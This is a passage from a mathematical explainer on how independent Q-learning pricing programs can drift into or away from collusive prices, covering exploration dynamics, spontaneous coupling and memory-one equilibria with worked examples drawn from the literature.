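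The second agent has the same kind of condition, with its own constants $c$ and $d$ in place of $a$ and $b$. Kianercy and Galstyan classify games by these constants. There is exactly one rest point if $a$ and $c$ have opposite signs, as in matching pennies, and there can be as many as three if they have the same sign. Games with three are typically coordination games, in which each agent wants to match the other, or anti-coordination games, in which each wants to do the opposite. The middle rest point is unstable and the outer two are stable. Above a critical temperature, only one rest point remains.

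### The shared-pool game

Banchio and Mantegazza study a dilemma in which two agents each hold 2 dollars and decide whether to invest them in a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor $g$ between 1 and 2, and the agents split it equally, regardless of who invested. With $g$ = 1.8, each gets 3.6 dollars if both invest and 2 if neither does. If only one invests, that agent gets 1.8, and the other has 3.8 because it also kept its 2 dollars.

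Cooperating earns 0.2 less whatever the other agent does (3.6 instead of 3.8, or 1.8 instead of 2). Hence $a$ = 0 and $b$ = −0.2, so each agent's rest point does not depend on the other agent, and there is only one rest point at each temperature. The log-odds of cooperation there are $b$ divided by the temperature, which gives −2 (a probability of 12%) at temperature 0.1 and −0.2 (a probability of 45%) at temperature 1.

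The equation can be solved exactly in this game because the log-odds approach their final value at the rate $\alpha$. For example, two agents that both start at 90% cooperation, with temperature 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.05, fall below 50% after about 15 rounds and below 15% after about 55.

The 45% cooperation rate shows how exploration can be mistaken for collusion. When both agents cooperate with probability $x$, each earns $2 + 1.6x$ on average. The competitive payoff is 2 and the fully cooperative payoff is 3.6, so the collusion index equals $x$, and two agents that chose each action with equal probability would score 0.5. An observer who measured an index of 0.45 at temperature 1 might suspect partial collusion, although both agents are choosing almost at random and lean slightly towards defection.

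Unequal update speeds do not move this rest point, since an estimate still stops changing only when it equals its target, but they can make it unstable. For plain Boltzmann Q-learning in this game, with a discount factor of zero, a linear stability test shows that the rest point is stable at temperature 1 but unstable at 0.1. Suppose that at temperature 0.1 one agent starts to cooperate a little more. The other agent's estimate for defecting soon rises, while its estimate for cooperating, which it updates seven times less often, lags behind. The other agent therefore cooperates less, which lowers the first agent's estimate for defecting and leads the first agent to cooperate even more. At temperature 1, each agent takes the two actions almost equally often, and this feedback is too weak to make the rest point unstable. The forecast of 12% therefore needs frequency adjustment or one of the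 other remedies, while the forecast of 45% is less sensitive to unequal update speeds.

### Conventions and a critical temperature

Next, suppose two agents each choose between A and B and receive 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The two conventions are both choosing A and both choosing B. The payoffs give $a$ = 2 and $b$ = −1. Equal probabilities are always a rest point.

Whether the agents stay at 50% depends on how strongly they react to each other. Suppose one agent's probability of choosing A rises by a small amount $\delta$. For the other agent, the advantage of A over B rises by $2\delta$, so its log-odds of choosing A rise by $2\delta/\tau$. Near 50%, a change in log-odds changes the probability by a quarter as much, so the other agent's probability of choosing A rises by $\delta/(2\tau)$. If the temperature $\tau$ is below 0.5, this response is larger than $\delta$, so the agents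 amplify each other's deviations and move towards a convention. If the temperature is above 0.5, the deviation dies out. Kianercy and Galstyan's general formula for symmetric games gives the same threshold.

The conventions weaken gradually as the temperature rises. At a temperature of 0.25, agents in the A convention choose A 98% of the time. This falls to 86% at 0.4 and 62% at 0.49, and at 0.5 the two conventions merge into random choice.

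In most coordination games the change is abrupt. In the stag hunt from the first section (4 each for a joint stag hunt, 1 for a lone attempt, 3 for hare), both conventions are stable at low temperatures, but the stag convention disappears at a temperature of about 0.32. Just below that temperature, the hunters still choose stag 88% of the time. Just above it, they choose stag about 0.2% of the time at the only remaining rest point. The convention that remains is the one that does better against a partner who chooses at random. Here that is hare, which gives both hunters less than stag.

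Lowering the temperature again doesn't return the agents to hunting stag, because the all-hare state is stable at low temperatures too. Yang, Piliouras and Basanta (2017), in *Bifurcation Mechanism Design*, propose using this effect deliberately. In one of their coordination games, the first agent initially takes its first action 5% of the time. After its temperature is raised until only one rest point is left and then returned to the starting value, the agent takes that action 99.7% of the time. A temporary increase in exploration can thus change a convention permanently, for better or worse depending on which convention remains at the higher temperature.

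### Why two-action learners settle down

Without exploration, the players in matching pennies cycle forever. With any positive temperature and two actions each, they settle. To see why, describe the pair by the two log-odds, $u$ and $v$. In the rescaled time,

$$\dot u = a y + b - \tau_1 u, \qquad \dot v = c x + d - \tau_2 v,$$

where $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the two agents' temperatures. Since $y$ depends only on $v$ and $x$ only on $u$, the payoff terms move points around without changing the area of any region they fill. The exploration terms shrink every such area at the constant rate $\tau_1 + \tau_2$. Now imagine a cycle, which would be a closed loop in this plane. Points inside the loop could never cross it, so the region inside would keep its area, and that contradicts the shrinking. In a plane, paths that stay bounded and cannot cycle have to end at rest points. Kianercy and Galstyan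 make this argument in outline, and Yang and colleagues supply a formal proof.

Convergence to the rest point can be slow enough to look like a cycle. When matching pennies pays 1 to the winner and 0 to the loser and the temperature is 0.01, the players' strategies circle the rest point about eight times before their distance from it falls to 37% of its initial value. Kianercy and Galstyan suspect that Tuyls and co-authors mistook such slow convergence for cycles in an earlier study.

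The guarantee holds only for up to two actions per agent. With three actions each, the state has four dimensions, and a closed loop no longer encloses a region that must keep its volume. Sato and Crutchfield simulated rock-paper-scissors between agents with slowly fading memories, varying the rewards for ties, and found stable cycles for some reward values and chaos for others. Both could also occur with two sellers choosing among 15 prices each, where the state has 28 dimensions.

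### When the agents explore at different rates

A game with a single Nash equilibrium can still have two stable outcomes if exploration keeps one agent from playing its equilibrium strategy. Suppose the first agent earns 1.1 more from A than from B if the second agent chooses A, and 0.1 more if the second agent chooses B. The second agent does better with A only if the first chooses A more than 80% of the time. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to choose A.

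Suppose the second agent hardly explores, the first has a temperature of 0.3, and the second does better with A only if the first chooses A more than 80% of the time. If the second agent chooses A, the first gets 1.1 more from A than from B and chooses A 98% of the time, so the second stays with A. If the second chooses B, the first gets only 0.1 more from A and chooses it just 58% of the time, so the second stays with B. Both states are therefore stable. If the first agent's temperature drops below about 0.07, the state where the second chooses B disappears, because even an advantage of 0.1 then makes the first choose A more than 80% of the time. Above about 0.79, the state where the second chooses A disappears, because the first agent is too random to reach 80%. This is one of Kianercy and Galstyan's examples with concrete payoffs filled in.

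Kianercy and Galstyan also state that agents with equal temperatures have only one rest point in any game with a single Nash equilibrium. That is true of the pricing game in the first section and of the shared-pool game, but it can fail in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the payoffs are 3 if both price high, 1 if both price low, 4.01 for undercutting and 0.99 for being undercut, with both temperatures at 0.05. A seller loses only 0.01 by pricing high against a low-priced rival, so it does so 45% of the time. The rival then has much to gain by undercutting, and prices high only 0.01% of the time. This state satisfies both conditions for a rest point and is stable, as is its mirror image. The symmetric rest point, where each prices high 10% of the time, is unstable. Two identical programs can therefore end up in unequal roles, so a forecaster needs to solve the two conditions separately instead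 of assuming that $x = y$.

### The forecast for memoryless sellers

In a prisoner's dilemma, the log-odds of pricing high are negative at every rest point, because the low price always earns more. Each seller therefore charges the high price less than half the time at any temperature, and only as exploration. As the temperature falls towards zero, high prices disappear and the sellers reach the competitive price.

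For the sellers in the first section, with payoffs of 8, −3, 9 and −1, the advantage of pricing high is $y - 2$. There is only one rest point, even if the sellers' temperatures differ. When both temperatures are 1, each seller charges the high price 13% of the time and the collusion index is 0.12. When both are 10, these rise to 46% and 0.43. The temperature alone produces these numbers, so a collusion index means little for such programs until we subtract the part that comes from exploration.

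A theorem by Banchio and Mantegazza supports the same conclusion for a much wider class of learning rules. If a program updates all its estimates equally fast and every action keeps occurring, it learns the dominant strategy in any game where every player has one, even against rivals that use other algorithms. They extend the result to a market with 100 possible prices and a cost of 2 per unit, where programs that explore a little and update all their estimates equally fast can learn only 2.03 and 2.13, the two competitive equilibria on that price list.

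So it makes sense to ask first whether a memoryless pricing program learns about the prices it did not charge. If it does, the equation predicts competition, with some deviations due to exploration. Otherwise, the forecast can be badly wrong. For example, in the same shared-pool game with $g$ = 1.8, epsilon-greedy learners that update only the action they take cooperate most of the time.

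## Deriving the dynamics of epsilon-greedy Q-learning

In the shared-pool game with $g$ = 1.8, the Boltzmann equation at temperature 0.1 predicts that each agent cooperates 12% of the time. For epsilon-greedy learners with ε = 0.1 that update only the value of the action they take, the predicted rate can be as high as 94%. Banchio and Mantegazza derive the equations that give the higher rate.

### A linear system for each pair of preferred actions

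An epsilon-greedy program's behaviour depends only on which of its estimates is highest, so it takes each action at a fixed rate until the ranking changes. The continuous-time limit therefore has a separate linear system for each pair of preferred actions, whether both programs prefer cooperation, both prefer defection, or they differ. To derive these systems, Banchio and Mantegazza let the programs act at the ticks of a random clock, then speed up the clock and shrink each learning step in proportion. They prove that the estimates follow the resulting equations over any fixed period in which no ranking changes.

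Suppose both programs prefer cooperation, and set the discount factor to zero so that the estimates are in dollars per round. With ε = 0.1, each program faces a rival that cooperates 95% of the time. Cooperating earns 0.95 × 3.6 + 0.05 × 1.8 = 3.51 on average, and defecting earns 0.95 × 3.8 + 0.05 × 2 = 3.71. Each estimate moves towards its average at a speed proportional to how often the program takes that action:

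$$\dot Q_C = 0.95\,\alpha\,(3.51 - Q_C), \qquad \dot Q_D = 0.05\,\alpha\,(3.71 - Q_D).$$

If both prefer defection, the payoffs are lower and the speeds swap places:

$$\dot Q_C = 0.05\,\alpha\,(1.89 - Q_C), \qquad \dot Q_D = 0.95\,\alpha\,(2.09 - Q_D).$$

The second system has an ordinary rest point at the competitive outcome, with estimates of 1.89 for cooperating and 2.09 for defecting. The first system has no ordinary rest point that the programs can reach, because the estimate for defecting would have to end up above the estimate for cooperating, and both programs would switch to defection before reaching it.

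### Motion along the boundary

Suppose the two estimates are both close to 3.5 when defection overtakes cooperation. Both programs now mostly defect, but defecting against a rival that does the same earns only 2.09 on average. The estimate for defecting falls quickly, while the estimate for cooperating hardly moves because it gets few updates, so cooperating soon has the higher estimate again. The systems on both sides of the boundary thus push the programs back to it.

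Banchio and Mantegazza treat this with a standard method for equations that jump. The state slides along the boundary, and its velocity is a weighted average of the velocities on the two sides, with weights that keep it from leaving. The weights can be read as the shares of time that the programs spend preferring each action. The sliding stops where both estimates equal

$$q = 1 + g + \sqrt{(g-1)\left(g - 1 - \varepsilon g + \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2 g\right)},$$

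which is about 3.509 for $g$ = 1.8 and ε = 0.1. At that point, defection gains on cooperation at a rate of 0.0094α while both programs prefer cooperation, and loses ground at a rate of 1.27α while both prefer defection. For the two to balance, the programs have to spend about 134 times as long preferring cooperation, or 99.3% of the time. Allowing for exploratory moves, each program cooperates in about 94% of rounds. The learning rate cancels out of this calculation. So does the discount factor, since a positive one raises both estimates at the boundary without changing the shares.

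The forecast holds only if learning starts in the cooperative outcome's basin of attraction. With these numbers, and starting estimates within the range of the payoffs, the programs end up competing only if they start with a higher estimate for defection than for cooperation, and the estimate for cooperation is no more than about 2.1 to 2.2 dollars. Banchio and Mantegazza's simulated programs started with estimates above the game's highest payoff, which puts them in the cooperative basin.

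### One cycle of cooperation and defection

In a real program the steps are finite, so the point on the boundary becomes a cycle. For example, two programs, A and B, with a learning rate of 0.05 have been cooperating. A's occasional exploratory defections, which yield a reward of 3.8, have just raised its estimate for defecting above its estimate for cooperating.

| Round | Moves (A, B) | Payoffs (A, B) | A's estimates afterwards: cooperate / defect | B's estimates afterwards: cooperate / defect |
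|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 3.50 / 3.51 | 3.50 / 3.48 |
| 1 | Defect, cooperate | 3.8, 1.8 | 3.50 / 3.52 | 3.42 / 3.48 |
| 2 | Defect, defect | 2, 2 | 3.50 / 3.45 | 3.42 / 3.41 |
| 3 | Cooperate, cooperate | 3.6, 3.6 | 3.51 / 3.45 | 3.42 / 3.41 |

A's defection lowers B's payoff so much that B defects in the next round. Joint defection then lowers each program's estimate for defecting. A's estimate for cooperating stays at 3.50, its value from when B was cooperating. Both programs return to cooperation in round 3, before A's estimate reflects what cooperating earns against a defector. The next cycle begins when exploration again raises one program's estimate for defecting above its estimate for cooperating.

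Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling, a correlation between separate learners' value estimates that keeps them on profitable joint actions. The programs explore independently, but each one's payoffs depend on what both do, so their estimates rise and fall together. B's response in round 2 resembles punishment, but neither program has any record of earlier rounds, and B would have responded the same way to a fall in profit from any other cause.

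### The exploration threshold

The cooperative point exists only if the expression under the square root is positive. Solving for ε gives the threshold

$$\underline{\varepsilon}(g) = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}}.$$

For $g$ = 1.8, the threshold is 1 − √(0.2/1.8), or about 0.67. At or above the threshold, every starting point leads to the competitive outcome. The threshold falls to 0.42 for $g$ = 1.5 and 0.18 for $g$ = 1.2, so less exploration is enough to eliminate cooperation when defection is more profitable. At the common setting of ε = 0.1, the formula predicts that cooperation can survive whenever $g$ exceeds about 1.1.

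Exploration breaks the coupling because it keeps the estimate for cooperating up to date. At ε = 0.67, a program that prefers defection still cooperates in one round out of three, and it soon learns that cooperating against a defector yields a low payoff. Below the threshold, the effect of exploration is gradual. With $g$ = 1.8, the programs still prefer cooperation about 90% of the time at ε = 0.5, and the share falls to 50% as ε reaches the threshold.

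As with Boltzmann learners, exploration alone keeps profits above the competitive level. Two programs that always prefer defection have a collusion index of about 0.33 at ε = 0.67, and the index rises with ε.

### Unequal starts and chaos

The proof assumes that both programs start with identical estimates. In the averaged equations, the estimates stay identical, which reduces the system from four dimensions to two. In the full system, the programs can differ, and Banchio and Mantegazza find chaos for various parameters and starting points. In one example, the distance between two copies of the system that started almost identically grew by 20 orders of magnitude. The full system also has no rest point on the surface where both programs are indifferent, so the cycles persist even when the steps become infinitely small.

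The evidence that the forecast holds for unequal starts is therefore numerical. In a simulated chaotic path, both programs spent over 90% of the time close to indifference between cooperating and defecting, and the formula for the share of time fitted simulations of the actual programs reasonably well. Those simulations used ε = 0.1, a learning rate of 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.9. A forecaster can use the formula to estimate long-run averages, but not to predict when the next spell of defection will begin.

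### Why equal updating speeds remove the effect

Suppose a program updates both estimates after every round, using what each action would have earned against the rival's actual move. Since defecting always earns 0.2 more, the gap $d = Q_D - Q_C$ follows

$$\dot d = \alpha\,(0.2 - d).$$

The gap approaches 0.2 from any starting point, and the equation does not include the rival's behaviour. In round 2 of the table, A would have lowered its estimate for cooperating by 0.085, because cooperation would have earned only 1.8. Its estimate for defecting fell by only 0.076, so A would have gone on defecting.

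So the exploration rule alone does not reverse the forecast. The Boltzmann equation assumes equal updating speeds, and an epsilon-greedy program with equal speeds also learns to defect. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that in any prisoner's dilemma, two identical learners that always take the action with the higher estimated value have a rest point on the boundary for some range of unequal speeds. Epsilon-greedy exploration with a small ε is a common way to make the speeds very unequal.

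The same reasoning explains why high prices in earlier simulations by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes depended on how the programs updated their estimates. In Banchio and Mantegazza's simplified version, two sellers with no costs charge either 0.5 or 2. Each earns 1 if both charge 2 and 0.625 if both charge 0.5, while a seller that undercuts the other earns 1.25. Programs that never explore and update only their estimate for the price they charge can stay at 2 forever. If they also update their estimate for the other price, the only rest point is for both to charge 0.5, with that price valued at 0.625 and the high price at 0.

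Coupling can also lead programs to divide a market. Banchio and Mantegazza simulated two advertisers whose programs choose which of three search keywords to bid on. One keyword is associated with each advertiser's brand, and the third is neutral. Bidding on all three is the dominant strategy, and when both programs do it, each advertiser earns 0.3 per round. The programs learned to do this in more than half of 50 runs. In 18 runs, each learned to avoid the other's brand keyword and earned 0.6 per round. These divisions occasionally broke down and re-formed, as cooperation does in the shared-pool game.

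### Learners that average all their rewards

*The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2026) studies a simpler kind of program, the multi-armed bandit algorithm. It estimates each action's value as the average of all the rewards that action has brought, so old rewards count as much as new ones. It has no discount factor, and like ordinary Q-learning it updates only the value of the action it takes.

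They show that a high price can look better only if the two sellers' moves match more often than they would by chance. For the shared-pool game, their formula adds the share of an agent's cooperative rounds in which the rival also cooperated to the share of its defecting rounds in which the rival also defected. Cooperation looks better when this sum exceeds $2/g$, which is 1.11 for $g$ = 1.8. If the agents move independently at fixed rates, the sum is 1, so cooperation never looks better when $g$ is below 2.

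In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the outcome depends on how the bandits explore:

- With a constant ε, they compete in the long run.
- If ε shrinks towards zero, they sometimes end up colluding.
- If they choose at random for a set number of rounds and then commit to the better-looking action, the chance of collusion is 25% after one round of exploration and falls exponentially as exploration gets longer.
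- Two identical bandits that follow a rule without any randomness always collude.

The first result appears to contradict spontaneous coupling, partly because of how Douglas and colleagues define collusion. They say that programs have learned to collude only if, from some round onwards, both always value the high price more. Two programs that prefer cooperation 99% of the time but keep returning to defection would not qualify. The averaging probably matters too, because after thousands of rounds a single reward barely changes an average. A bandit therefore reacts slowly when its rival undercuts it, and the two are less likely to switch together.

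### Sellers that reprice at different times

In the shared-pool game both programs move in every round, which lets them return to cooperation together. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, remove this feature. Each of their sellers reprices at random moments, and whenever one does, the other reprices at the same moment with probability $q$. (Other researchers use "asynchronous" for programs that update only the estimate of the action taken, which is a separate matter.)

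They ran memoryless epsilon-greedy programs in a market like that of Calvano and colleagues, with 20 prices and 100 runs for each setting. Collusion rose with $q$ and almost disappeared when $q$ was low. At $q$ = 0 the collusion index was about as low as in the competitive equilibria on the price list, where it is at most 0.043.

A second experiment supports their explanation. Conjeaud and colleagues first had two programs, each with two prices to choose from, reprice together for 100,000 rounds, and the programs went through the usual cycles. They then switched the programs to independent repricing. The estimates fell steadily, and the programs ended up charging the low price most of the time. When both prices are low and one program tries the high price, its rival's price stays low until the rival next reprices. The first program therefore learns that the high price pays badly, which it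 would not have learned if both had raised their prices at once.

This may be the most serious limit on applying the forecast of cooperation to real markets. Conjeaud and colleagues note that bidders in a repeated auction naturally act at the same time, but they think retailers are very unlikely to do so.

Exploration rates can differ as well. Conjeaud (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, proves that if one memoryless program never explores and its rival does, both end up assigning the highest estimated value to the competitive action. A long enough run of low prices from the rival pushes the first program's estimates for every other action below the value of competing. Because that program never explores, those estimates can't recover and it never returns to a high price. But firms have a reason to avoid this combination, since the one that explores earns less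 than the competitive profit. Conjeaud also shows that if each firm chooses its exploration rate to maximise its own long-run profit, both earn more than the competitive profit in every equilibrium in which neither randomises its choice.

### The long run and the waiting time

Xu and Zhao (2026), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, dispute that coupling lasts. They first tested Banchio and Mantegazza's formula away from its original settings:

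- The formula predicts more cooperation at lower exploration rates. When Xu and Zhao cut ε from 0.1 to 0.00001, cooperation fell for values of $g$ up to 1.6.
- It predicts that the discount factor makes no difference. Cutting it from 0.99 to 0.01 substantially reduced cooperation over the same range of $g$.
- It should become more accurate as the learning rate shrinks. At ε = 0.00001, cutting the learning rate from 0.05 to 0.005 meant that cooperation appeared only when $g$ was about 1.8 or more.

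Xu and Zhao attribute the discrepancies to the averaging in the continuous-time limit. Two programs that start identical stay identical in the averaged equations, but real programs explore at different moments and drift apart. Once they have drifted far enough to settle on defection, they rarely stop defecting.

Their own theorem keeps the learning rate fixed and lets the exploration rate go to zero. It covers two-player games in which the higher-priced seller gets a fixed low payoff and some price cut is always profitable, including the prisoner's dilemma and price competition with identical goods. In these games, competition is the only stochastically stable outcome, meaning the only one whose share of the programs' time over an infinitely long run does not shrink to zero as the exploration rate does. The theorem does not give the share at a fixed exploration rate such as ε = 0.1. It also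 does not cover programs whose exploration fades during training, which can get stuck at a high price.

The proof compares how hard it is to leave each outcome. Without exploration, two programs can stay forever at any price they share. From any of these states except the competitive one, they can reach competition through a series of single exploratory moves, settling again after each. Leaving the competitive state takes at least two exploratory moves close together. If ε is 0.001, single exploratory moves happen roughly once every thousand rounds, and two close together roughly once every million.

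Reaching competition may still take longer than any market lasts. Xu and Zhao simulated price competition with 100 prices and found that the waiting time grew faster than exponentially with the discount factor. They model the process as a random walk towards competition, in which an exploratory move can lead forwards or backwards. The waiting time grows roughly in proportion to the length of the walk if forward moves are more likely, but exponentially if backward moves are. For instance, a walk of 50 steps takes about 480 exploratory moves on average if the probability of moving forwards is 0.3 and that of moving backwards is 0.2, but about 19 billion if the two probabilities are swapped.

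Backward steps come from exploring unprofitable prices. When a program tries a very low price, the update adds the discounted value of the program's best price to the small profit, so the estimate for the low price can rise even though it was a poor choice. The program later chooses that price because of its high estimate, earns less than estimated and goes back to a higher price, often together with its rival. When Xu and Zhao stopped even one of the two programs from exploring unprofitable prices, the walk tended to move forwards and the programs reached competitive prices in a manageable time.

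In the shared-pool game, the waiting time rises sharply with $g$. With a learning rate of 0.005 and ε = 0.00001, the programs reached mutual defection even at $g$ = 1.87, where defecting against a cooperator adds only 0.13 dollars to a payoff of 3.74. So spontaneous coupling can describe what buyers experience for a very long time, even if it is not the final outcome.

### The opposite limit under Boltzmann exploration

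Arthur Dolgopolov analysed Q-learners in the prisoner's dilemma in 2024. According to Conjeaud's summary, he found that mutual defection is the only stochastically stable outcome under epsilon-greedy exploration, but that Boltzmann exploration allows some cooperation, depending on the payoffs and the learning rate. The forecasts for the shared-pool game were the opposite, with the Boltzmann equation leading to defection and the epsilon-greedy equations to cooperation.

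This happens because only Boltzmann exploration makes the chance of trying an action depend on how much worse it looks. At temperature 0.1, a program tries an action that looks 0.2 worse about 12% of the time, but one that looks 1 worse only about once in 22,000 rounds. If two programs are cooperating and both have very low estimates for defecting, they almost never try it. Lowering the temperature lengthens the wait before they defect far more than it would if the gap were small, so this kind of cooperation can outlast mutual defection.

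The Boltzmann equation describes programs with a fixed temperature and equal updating speeds, while Dolgopolov's result applies to programs that update only the action they take, in the limit as exploration disappears.

### Which derivation fits a given program

The most important thing to check in the code is which estimates change after a move. If only one does, the next thing to check is how fast the program learns compared with how often it explores. An estimate mostly reflects its last $1/\alpha$ updates. Over that many rounds, an epsilon-greedy program makes about $\varepsilon/\alpha$ random moves. Banchio and Mantegazza's limit applies when this number is large, and Xu and Zhao's when it is close to zero. With ε = 0.1 and α = 0.05 it is 2, which fits neither limit well, so a forecast for such a program needs support from a simulation.

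| What the program does | Where to start |
|---|---|
| Updates every estimate after each round | The replicator equation with an exploration term for Boltzmann choice; a search for dominant actions for other rules |
| Updates only the action taken, with Boltzmann choice at a fixed temperature | The same equation, plus a stability test with unequal updating speeds |
| Updates only the action taken, epsilon-greedy, $\varepsilon/\alpha$ well above 1 | Linear systems joined at the boundary |
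| Updates only the action taken, epsilon-greedy, $\varepsilon/\alpha$ close to zero | Moves between resting states, with an estimate of the waiting time |
| Stops exploring after a while | Simulation from realistic starting estimates |

All the entries assume the program has no memory of earlier rounds. For the boundary method, the forecaster also has to confirm that the sellers reprice at the same time and explore at similar rates.

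Someone without access to the code can test how the program updates by letting it settle against a scripted rival, then changing the rival's behaviour so that a price the program has not been using becomes the most profitable. A program that updates every estimate will move to that price without having tried it, whereas one that updates only the estimate for the price it charges normally has to find it by exploring.

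## Adding memory: when collusive strategies are stable

A pricing program that remembers the last round can punish a rival for undercutting. In *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, Compte (2023) notes that value estimates without memory cannot support collusion once exploration dies away, so programs have to condition on their rivals' prices.

Memory also makes the forecast much harder. With two prices, the last round has four possible outcomes, and a memory-one strategy sets a price for each. There are 2⁴ = 16 such strategies, or 256 pairs for two sellers. Remembering two rounds raises the number of strategies to 65,536. With one round of memory and the 15 prices in Calvano and colleagues' benchmark experiment, the number of strategies has 265 digits.

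### Grim trigger against always undercutting

The simplest model has only two of these strategies, and every seller in a large population follows one of them for the whole repeated game. A grim-trigger seller prices high until somebody prices low, and then prices low forever. An always-undercut seller prices low in every round. The payoffs per round are T = 1, R = 0.8, P = 0.1 and S = 0.

With a discount factor γ of 0.8, the first round has a weight of 0.2 in a seller's average payoff and all later rounds together have a weight of 0.8. The averages are:

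| Own strategy | Against grim trigger | Against always undercut |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 0.8 | 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 |
| Always undercut | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28 | 0.1 |

If a share $x$ of the population plays grim trigger, a grim-trigger seller out-earns an undercutter by

$$(0.8 - 0.28)\,x - (0.1 - 0.08)(1-x) = 0.54x - 0.02,$$

and the replicator equation is $\dot x = x(1-x)(0.54x - 0.02)$. The collusive basin therefore begins at a share of 0.02/0.54, or 3.7%. A grim-trigger seller who meets an undercutter loses 0.1 once, whereas two grim-trigger sellers gain in every round, so a few of them are enough.

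When sellers are less patient, grim trigger needs a much larger initial share of the population to spread. At γ = 0.3, grim trigger earns 0.8 against itself, while an undercutter earns 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73 against it. Against an undercutter, grim trigger earns 0.03 and undercutting earns 0.1. If $x$ is the share of sellers playing grim trigger, its advantage is $0.07x - 0.07(1-x)$, which is positive when $x$ is above 50%. For any discount factor above 0.22, grim trigger spreads once its share exceeds $0.1(1-\gamma)/(0.8\gamma - 0.1)$. This threshold reaches 100% at a discount factor of 0.22, below which grim trigger is no longer stable.

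If two individual programs both start with a probability of playing grim trigger above the threshold, they move towards grim trigger. If both start below it, they move towards undercutting. If one starts above and the other below, the outcome depends on which crosses the threshold first.

Adding a third type, sellers who always price high, weakens the result. They earn 0.8 against grim trigger, exactly what grim trigger earns against itself, so selection does not keep them out. When γ = 0.8, if their share drifts by chance above about 72%, undercutters earn more than 0.8 and can invade.

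This model does not yet describe a Q-learner. The replicator equation compares complete strategies by their payoffs over the whole game, but a Q-learner with one round of memory updates only one of its eight estimates each round. Grim trigger and always undercutting differ only in the price they set after both sellers have priced high. Two programs that price low except when exploring reach that situation only when both try the high price in the same round. With ε = 0.1, this happens on average once in 400 rounds, and what each program then learns depends on how the other reacts. While learning, the programs can also pass through any of the 14 strategies that the model leaves out.

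### Three memory-one equilibria

Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, worked out which strategies can survive this kind of learning. In their model, two players take turns learning the best memory-one strategy against the other's current one. A symmetric equilibrium is a strategy that is the best reply to itself in all four situations, including those that never arise in play. Of the 16 strategies, three qualify over a range of discount factors. The table lists them alongside tit-for-tat, which copies the rival's last move, and gives the conditions for the payoffs above.

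| Strategy | After both high | After only the rival low | After only own price low | After both low | Equilibrium if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-defect (always undercut) | Low | Low | Low | Low | Always |
| Grim trigger | High | Low | Low | Low | γ > (T − R)/(T − P) = 0.22 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | High | Low | Low | High | γ > (T − R)/(R − P) = 0.29 |
| Tit-for-tat | High | Low | High | Low | Not in general |

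A program that plays win-stay, lose-shift (also called Pavlov) repeats its last price if that price brought one of the two higher payoffs, and otherwise switches. If one of two such programs undercuts the other, it gains T − R in that round. In the next round both price low, so the undercutter loses R − P, and then both return to the high price. Undercutting is unprofitable if γ(R − P) exceeds T − R, which gives the condition in the table. Under grim trigger the loss lasts forever, so less patience is enough to deter undercutting.

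Tit-for-tat fails because a rival that plays it copies the program's last price. If the program priced high last round, the rival will price high next, whether the rival's own last price was high or low. The program therefore faces the same choice with the same consequences in both cases, so it cannot strictly prefer to price high after the rival priced high and low after the rival priced low, as tit-for-tat requires.

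Exploration also disrupts grim trigger far more than win-stay, lose-shift. At ε = 0.1, two programs that kept to grim trigger would both price high in only 2.5% of rounds, compared with about 82% for win-stay, lose-shift. The programs that Calvano and colleagues trained behaved more like win-stay, lose-shift, returning to high prices within a few periods of a forced price cut.

Longer memory adds equilibria. *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2021) finds three equilibria when players remember two rounds, some of them variants of grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift, and proves that they remain equilibria when players remember more. But with these payoffs, permanent high prices cannot be an equilibrium below γ = 0.22, no matter how much the players remember, because permanent low prices are already the harshest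 punishment available.

### A folk theorem for learners

In the theory of repeated games, the folk theorem states that sufficiently patient players can support almost any outcome as an equilibrium, provided each earns more than the others could hold it down to. Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024), in *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, prove a version for programs that learn independently. For every such outcome there is an equilibrium with payoffs as close to it as desired, and the programs will play that equilibrium with high probability if they start near enough to it. The proof has several conditions:

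- The equilibrium must be strict, which means that every departure from it costs the player something. With a tie, the smallest error in an estimate could reverse a preference. Standard folk-theorem equilibria are not always strict, but adding one round to each punishment makes them so.
- It must need only finite recall, because a program's table of estimates is finite. How many rounds the programs have to remember depends on the outcome.
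- The players must be patient and see each other's past actions. If they see only a public signal such as the market price, the result carries over to equilibria that are strict and use finite recall.
- Learning steps must be small and shrink over time. In the proof for Q-learning, exploration also fades in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of rounds so far.

"Near" is a strong requirement for Q-learners. The proof requires every estimate to start within a quarter of the smallest gap between the best and second-best action in any situation, measured from the estimate's final value. In the example with γ = 0.8, the final estimates under grim trigger range from 0.4 to 4 and the smallest gap is 0.1, so every estimate has to start within 0.025 of its final value. For win-stay, lose-shift the margin is 0.09.

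Programs that start this close already prefer the equilibrium price in every situation. The theorem shows that, with high probability, they never stop preferring it. The proof ensures this partly by requiring exploration to be extremely rare. For a 95% guarantee in the grim-trigger example, the chance of exploring has to start at about 1 in 100,000 and fall from there, so the chance that two programs make even one exploratory move between them in a million rounds is about 3 in 10,000. These bounds are loose, and real programs may tolerate much more exploration, but the theorem doesn't show how much.

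A second theorem in the same work covers learners that shift probability between complete strategies, a family that includes gradient learning and the replicator equation. If they start near the equilibrium, these learners converge with high probability either to it or to strategies that differ from it only in how they respond to events that never occur. The unconditional high pricers in the grim-trigger model differ from grim trigger in this way. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues leave for later work the case where such a learner adjusts its behaviour separately in each situation.

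In the pricing game, the theorem covers every feasible pair of payoffs in which both sellers earn more than 0.1. The collusion index can then be anything from just above 0 to 1, so a forecaster can learn almost nothing about prices from the theorem alone. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues acknowledge that critics sometimes hold this breadth against folk theorems, but add that sellers at a poor equilibrium have a stable, more profitable one to discover.

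### What the programs observe

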